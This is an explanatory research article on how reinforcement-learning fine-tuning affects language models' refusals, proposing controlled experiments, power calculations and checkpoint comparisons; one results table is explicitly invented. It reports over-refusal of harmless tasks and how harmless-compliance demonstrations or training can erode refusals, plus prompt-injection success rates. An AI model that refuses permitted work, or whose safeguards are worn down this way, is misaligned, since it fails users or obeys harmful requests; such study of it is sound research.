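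The safety check can't explain every improvement. A trained Qwen3-4B model used it on only 0.1 percent of turns, yet the success rate of direct attempts to plant malicious instructions fell from 46 to 29 percent. The model's refusal rate on harmless tasks rose from 13 to 23 percent, which may partly explain the drop.

Agarwal and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same structure without training them. They report that refusals of harmful tasks rose from zero to over 90 percent in both. The initial figure of zero is probably misleading for GPT-5. Without the structure, it scored 0.11 on harmful tasks and 0.68 on matched harmless ones, which suggests that it was already declining many harmful tasks in ways the refusal count didn't include.

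Phi-4, a Microsoft model that refused too much at first, refused less after training. Its refusal rate fell from 43 to 19 percent on harmless tasks and from 94 to 88 percent on harmful ones, while the success rate of direct attacks rose from 19 to 28 percent.

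## Experiments that can tell the mechanisms apart

Suppose a developer trains a model on maths with GRPO and finds that it refuses harmful requests as often as before. Several explanations fit this result equally well: the training set contained no harmful prompts, the model learned from its own rollouts, the KL penalty limited how much it changed, or most of its stored weights stayed the same. Transfer may also have weakened some refusals while sharpening strengthened others, so that the two effects cancelled out.

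To identify a cause, an experiment has to change one feature of training and hold the others fixed. Adding an SFT run for comparison usually changes the source of the text, the penalty, the learning rate and the reward all at once, and often the prompts too. The learning rate alone can affect forgetting. When Chen and colleagues cut it from 0.0001 to 0.00001 for SFT on a model's own saved answers, the model forgot less but didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

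### What each mechanism predicts

| Mechanism | Intervention that isolates it | Prediction for refusals | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward signal on harmful prompts | Add harmful prompts to a maths set, with a constant reward in one run and a reward for answering in another | Unchanged with the constant reward, fewer when answering pays | Maths alone removes about as many refusals as paying for harmful answers |
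| On-policy data | Train on fresh rollouts or on saved text, then compare at equal task score and at equal KL drift | Fresh rollouts preserve more at equal score, but not at equal drift | No difference at equal score |
| KL penalty | Set $\beta$ to zero, or apply the penalty to harmful prompts | Most losses at zero, fewest with the penalty on harmful prompts | The same losses in every run |
| Sparse weight changes | Restore groups of changed weights, or transplant them into the starting model | Refusals depend on whether the changes reach a particular group of weights | Any random group of the same size has the same effect |
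| Direct pressure | Remove training prompts that the starting model sometimes refuses | Losses shrink or disappear | The same losses without those prompts |
| Sharpening | Hold entropy near its starting level | Refusal rates stop moving toward 0 and 100 percent | Rates move just as far with entropy held |
| Transfer | Measure gradient overlap between the training prompts and each harmful prompt | Largest losses where the overlap predicts them | Predicted and measured changes are unrelated |

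Restoring weights to their starting values undoes part of the training, so some refusals may return whichever weights researchers choose. As a control, they should also restore an equal number of changed weights at random, and check the maths score each time. Transplanting tests the same weights in the other direction, by copying their trained values into the starting model. If restoring a group of weights brings refusals back and transplanting it removes them, the changes to that group very probably caused the loss of refusals.

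Holding entropy fixed requires an extra term in the objective, which can change how much the model learns from the reward. Runs with and without the term should therefore be compared at equal task scores.

For gradient overlap, researchers can allow for Adam's rescaling of each step by using the weight change that training actually produced. If $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are the weights before and after a few steps, the predicted change for a harmful prompt $x'$ is

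$$\Delta\ln p_{\text{refuse}}(x')\approx\nabla_\theta\ln p_{\text{refuse}}(x')\cdot(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

The gradient comes from the starting model, and the probability of its usual refusal opening can stand in for $p_{\text{refuse}}$. If the prediction fails after ten steps, it is very unlikely to hold after a thousand.

### Equal scores and equal drift

Final checkpoints are hard to compare because training methods rarely teach a model the same amount. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gained 60.4 points on the arithmetic puzzles with GRPO and 7.5 with REINFORCE, and neither method caused any average loss on other tasks. Because REINFORCE taught the model far less, this result is weak evidence about how much forgetting it causes. On instruction following, the gains were nearly equal, at 18.4 points for GRPO and 17.8 for REINFORCE, but the average losses were 3.4 and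 7.7 points. This fairer comparison weakens the team's claim that the two methods cause about equally little forgetting, though one pair of results can't establish that REINFORCE causes more.

A better procedure is to save checkpoints throughout each run and measure the task score, refusal rate and KL drift at each one. Researchers can then compare refusal rates at checkpoints with equal task scores.

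Comparing methods at equal drift tests whether fresh rollouts protect refusals by keeping the model near its starting point. If they do, their advantage should appear at equal score and vanish at equal drift. An advantage that remains at equal drift must have another cause. Shenfeld and colleagues made this kind of comparison with handwritten digits, running SFT on two arbitrary sets of correct labels. The two sets gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but forgetting followed the same curve when plotted against drift.

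The team also tested other possible predictors of forgetting in that experiment. Drift explained 96 percent of the variance, while the size of the weight changes explained 34 to 58 percent, depending on the measure, and changes in the network's internal activations explained 52 to 55 percent. Researchers could repeat this comparison for refusals, and they should measure drift on both training prompts and harmful prompts. However, drift on harmful prompts partly measures the outcome itself, so a strong correlation there would explain little.

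### Random and constant rewards

A random reward leaves the training procedure in place but removes the information in the reward. The software gives each rollout a 1 or a 0 by coin toss. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that this reward carries no information about which answers are correct. Two runs with the same random draws but different answer checkers produce the same rollouts, updates and final model, because training never uses the checker.

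The proof holds for any checker, including one that detects refusals. If refusals decline under a random reward, the cause can't be higher rewards for answers than for refusals.

A random-reward control can itself change the model, though. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, describes a case in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

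Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. It completed 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8 percent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that random rewards helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers because GRPO's clipping favours tokens that are already likely. According to Mao and colleagues, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead attributes the gains to the model's strength, because an accurate model produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random.

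With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token that starts at a probability of 0.9 has an upper clipping limit of 1.08, which it can never reach, and a lower limit of 0.72. Clipping therefore never stops the probability from rising, but it does stop further decreases below 0.72, so random rewards can raise the probability on average. Since refusals tend to open with the same few words, random rewards might strengthen them on any training prompt the model usually refuses. Updating the weights only once per batch prevents this, because clipping then never takes effect.

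Prompts can affect the outcome of training even when the reward is random. Mao and colleagues trained an OLMo-2 model on random tokens with random rewards. When a standard instruction to solve a maths problem surrounded the tokens, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. A random-reward control for refusals should therefore use the same prompts as the main run.

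In another experiment, the team separated the effect of the starting model from that of the training data. They took two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, and trained both on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. With rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. With rollouts from the later checkpoint, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points respectively. The gains were in arithmetic, but taking two checkpoints that had different safety training and training both on identical rollouts would show how much the starting model matters for refusals.

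A constant reward is a simpler control. In GRPO it makes every advantage zero, so the weights don't change unless there is a penalty or weight decay. Without those, any apparent change in refusals comes from sampling, the judge or a mistake in the evaluation. Researchers can also shuffle the real rewards within each group of rollouts. This keeps the size of the updates realistic, although the checker still determines which groups produce an update.

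### A design with eight cells

Testing every combination of several training features shows whether the effect of one depends on another. For example, an experiment could train an instruction-tuned model on coding and security exercises with automatic tests, varying the source of the rollouts, the KL penalty, and whether the training set includes prompts that the model sometimes refuses. Two settings for each feature give eight combinations.

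In half of the cells, the current model generates new rollouts at every step, while in the other half the starting model generates all the rollouts before training begins. Both halves raise the probability of correct rollouts and ignore wrong ones, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that directly lowering the probability of saved wrong answers made training unstable. The expected update is the same in both halves at the first step, when the current model is still the starting model. Any later difference comes from the saved rollouts no longer matching what the current model would generate.

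The penalty is either off or set to $\beta=0.05$, the two settings that Chen and colleagues compared. Every cell that uses the penalty applies it to fresh rollouts, even if the cell learns from saved text. Otherwise, changing the source of the training text would also change the penalty.

In one set of training prompts, a tenth are exercises that the starting model refuses in 20 to 80 percent of samples. The other set contains the same exercises, reworded so that the model doesn't refuse them. Researchers would need several hundred samples per prompt to reliably screen out rare refusals from the second set, because a prompt with a 2 percent refusal rate has a 52 percent chance of producing no refusals in 32 samples.

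These features are worth testing together because fresh rollouts may protect refusals in general but speed up their loss on the training prompts. For a prompt with refusal probability $p$ and success rate $q$ among its other responses, the push on the log-odds of refusing is $-p(1-p)q$ with fresh rollouts. With saved rollouts it is $-p(1-p_0)q_0$, where $p_0$ and $q_0$ are the starting values. If the model starts by refusing 90 percent of the time and $q$ stays at 0.6, both pushes begin at −0.054. When the refusal rate has dropped to 50 percent, the push is −0.15 with fresh rollouts and −0.03 with saved ones.

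The researchers would run each cell with five seeds, which set the random choices in training, for 40 runs in total. They would then compare how models with equal task scores respond to harmful prompts that were not in the training set. The table shows invented results for the average change in refusal rate, in percentage points.

| Sometimes-refused prompts in training | $\beta$ | Fresh rollouts | Saved rollouts |
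|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | −1 | −7 |
| No | 0.05 | −1 | −5 |
| Yes | 0 | −13 | −14 |
| Yes | 0.05 | −11 | −12 |

On average across the other settings, including sometimes-refused prompts reduces refusals by 9 points, using saved rollouts instead of fresh ones reduces them by 3, and removing the penalty reduces them by 1.5. The reduction from saved rollouts is 5 points when the training set contains no sometimes-refused prompts, but only 1 point when it does. Comparing a pair of runs from one half of the table would therefore have given a misleading estimate of this effect in the other half.

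Every run contributes to all three average effects, so each average compares 20 runs with 20 others. If runs with identical settings differ by a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95 percent margin on each average effect is about 2.6 points. The experiment would then show that the prompts have an effect and, narrowly, that the saved rollouts do, but it could not distinguish the penalty's effect from zero. The margin for the interaction is twice as wide, 5.2 points, so a difference of 4 points between the two benefits would also be inconclusive. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effects would take 160 runs, which is realistic only for small models and short runs.

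### Refusal rates in bins

Because sharpening can leave the overall refusal rate unchanged, researchers should group harmful prompts by their initial refusal probability and report each group separately. The next table shows how refusal rates would change under general erosion, which lowers the log-odds of refusing by 1 on every prompt, and under sharpening, which doubles the log-odds. Sharpening raises rates above 50 percent and lowers rates below it.

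| Initial refusal rate | After general erosion | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 14% | 16% |
| 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 70% | 46% | 84% |
| 90% | 77% | 99% |

The prompts useful for telling the two mechanisms apart are those the model refuses more than half the time but not always. On prompts that the model usually answers, both mechanisms lower the refusal rate.

Sorting prompts by their measured refusal rates can make refusals appear to erode when they haven't. Suppose researchers draw five responses per prompt and put the prompts refused all five times in the top group. A prompt with a true refusal rate of 80 percent has about a one in three chance of being included. When the researchers test it again after training, its rate will probably look lower even if the model hasn't changed. They can avoid this by using one batch of samples from the starting model to sort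 the prompts and a separate batch to measure the initial rates.

### How many prompts to test

Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful prompts and researchers want to detect a fall to 85 percent. They want an 80 percent chance of finding it (80 percent power) with the usual 5 percent significance level. If they test the two models on different prompts, with one response to each, the number of prompts needed per model is approximately

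$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.90\times0.10+0.85\times0.15\big]}{0.05^2}\approx 680$$

Cho and colleagues used safety sets of 40, 100, 178 and 1,000 prompts. By the same formula, a set of each size could detect the following falls from 90 percent.

| Prompts per model | Smallest fall detected with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 40 | 25 points |
| 100 | 15 points |
| 178 | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points |

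Giving both models the same prompts, as the team did, reduces the number of prompts needed. That number then depends on how many prompts switch between refusal and answer. If 8 percent go from refusal to answer and 3 percent go the other way, the net fall in refusals is still 5 points, but about 340 prompts are enough to detect it. Even so, a set of 40 prompts can reveal only a very large change.

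### Why runs count more than prompts

For a claim about a training method, the sample size is the number of training runs, and adding test prompts helps little. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, the total standard deviation is about 4.1 points with 1,000 prompts per model and 4.0 with 10,000. Detecting a 5-point difference between two methods would take about ten runs of each.

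The experiments by Mao and colleagues show how misleading a single run can be. When they trained the later OLMo-2 checkpoint on the earlier one's rollouts, one of the 16 runs went from 13.5 to 80 percent accuracy. The average gain across all 16 was only 4.5 points, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Random rewards probably make results unusually erratic, but the team's runs with correct rewards varied too, with four from the same checkpoint ending between 61.5 and 90.5 percent.

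Repeating runs from one starting model supports conclusions only about that model. Two OLMo checkpoints both started out solving 3.5 percent of the arithmetic problems, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5 and 55 percent. Models with equal initial refusal rates might also respond very differently to the same training, so a general claim about RLVR needs several starting models as well as several seeds.

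### When no significant change means no change

Non-significant results, like those of Cho and colleagues, may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect a loss of refusals. To show that refusals survive, researchers have to rule out any loss larger than a limit they set beforehand.

Ruling out a meaningful loss of refusals usually takes more data than looking for a difference. Suppose the starting refusal rate is 90 percent, the tolerable loss is 2 points and training truly has no effect. With separate prompts for each model and a one-sided 5 percent test, researchers need about 2,800 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a larger loss. If they also want to rule out a gain of more than 2 points, they need about 3,900 per model.

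The number of runs needed can be a bigger obstacle. Ruling out a 2-point average loss takes about 50 runs per method if the standard deviation across repeated runs is 4 points, but only about four or five if it is 1 point. It is hard to choose a sensible number without first measuring this variation, so a pilot with a handful of runs of the same setup would be a good use of compute.

### Released checkpoints as natural experiments

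Most teams can't afford dozens of large training runs, but they can test the checkpoints that developers release after each stage of training. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested OLMo-3.1-32B after SFT, DPO and RLVR.

They filled the earlier turns of a conversation with demonstrations in which an assistant answered requests, then asked the model a harmful question. Some demonstrations answered harmful requests and others answered harmless ones. The test set contained 1,404 harmful questions, and the classifier WildGuard decided whether each response was a refusal. They fitted the probability of compliance, $P$, with

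$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=b_0+b_1\ln(N_h+1)+b_2\ln(N_b+1)$$

where $N_h$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless demonstrations. A positive $b_2$ means that seeing the assistant answer harmless requests makes the model more likely to answer a harmful one. The intervals in the table follow from the published coefficients and p-values.

| Checkpoint | $b_2$ | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
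|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | +0.092 | $1.3\times10^{-39}$ | 0.078 to 0.106 |
| After DPO | −0.011 | 0.13 | −0.026 to 0.003 |
| After RLVR | −0.012 | 0.11 | −0.026 to 0.003 |

After SFT, going from no harmless demonstrations to 31 would multiply the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.4. The later coefficients were not significant, and Dai and Patel conclude from this that DPO eliminated the effect. A lack of significance is weak evidence on its own, but the confidence intervals support most of their conclusion. They allow only a very small positive effect after DPO, and the drop from SFT to DPO is about ten standard errors.

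In the same figures, the coefficient changed by less than 0.001 between DPO and RLVR, with a margin of about 0.02 either way, so RLVR could have restored at most about a fifth of the effect seen after SFT. The margins are approximate because the calculation treats about 42,000 responses as independent, although each question appears about 30 times.

All those responses still come from one SFT run, one DPO run and one RLVR run, and another DPO run with different data might not have had the same effect. Because the developers applied RLVR only after DPO, when there was almost no effect left to remove, we can't tell what RLVR would have done to the SFT checkpoint. Each stage also changed the training data along with the method, so the comparison can show which stage changed the behaviour but not what about that stage caused the change.

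The study measures how a model reacts to examples in its prompt, which may differ from how it reacts to training on them, but it suggests a useful training experiment. If harmless training weakens refusals because the model links general helpfulness with answering harmful requests, the same RLVR run should weaken refusals more in the SFT checkpoint than in the DPO checkpoint. Both are public, so researchers could train each on the same coding tasks with several seeds and compare how much their refusal rates fall. Because the checkpoints may start with different refusal rates, the comparison should use harmful prompts that both initially refuse about equally often.
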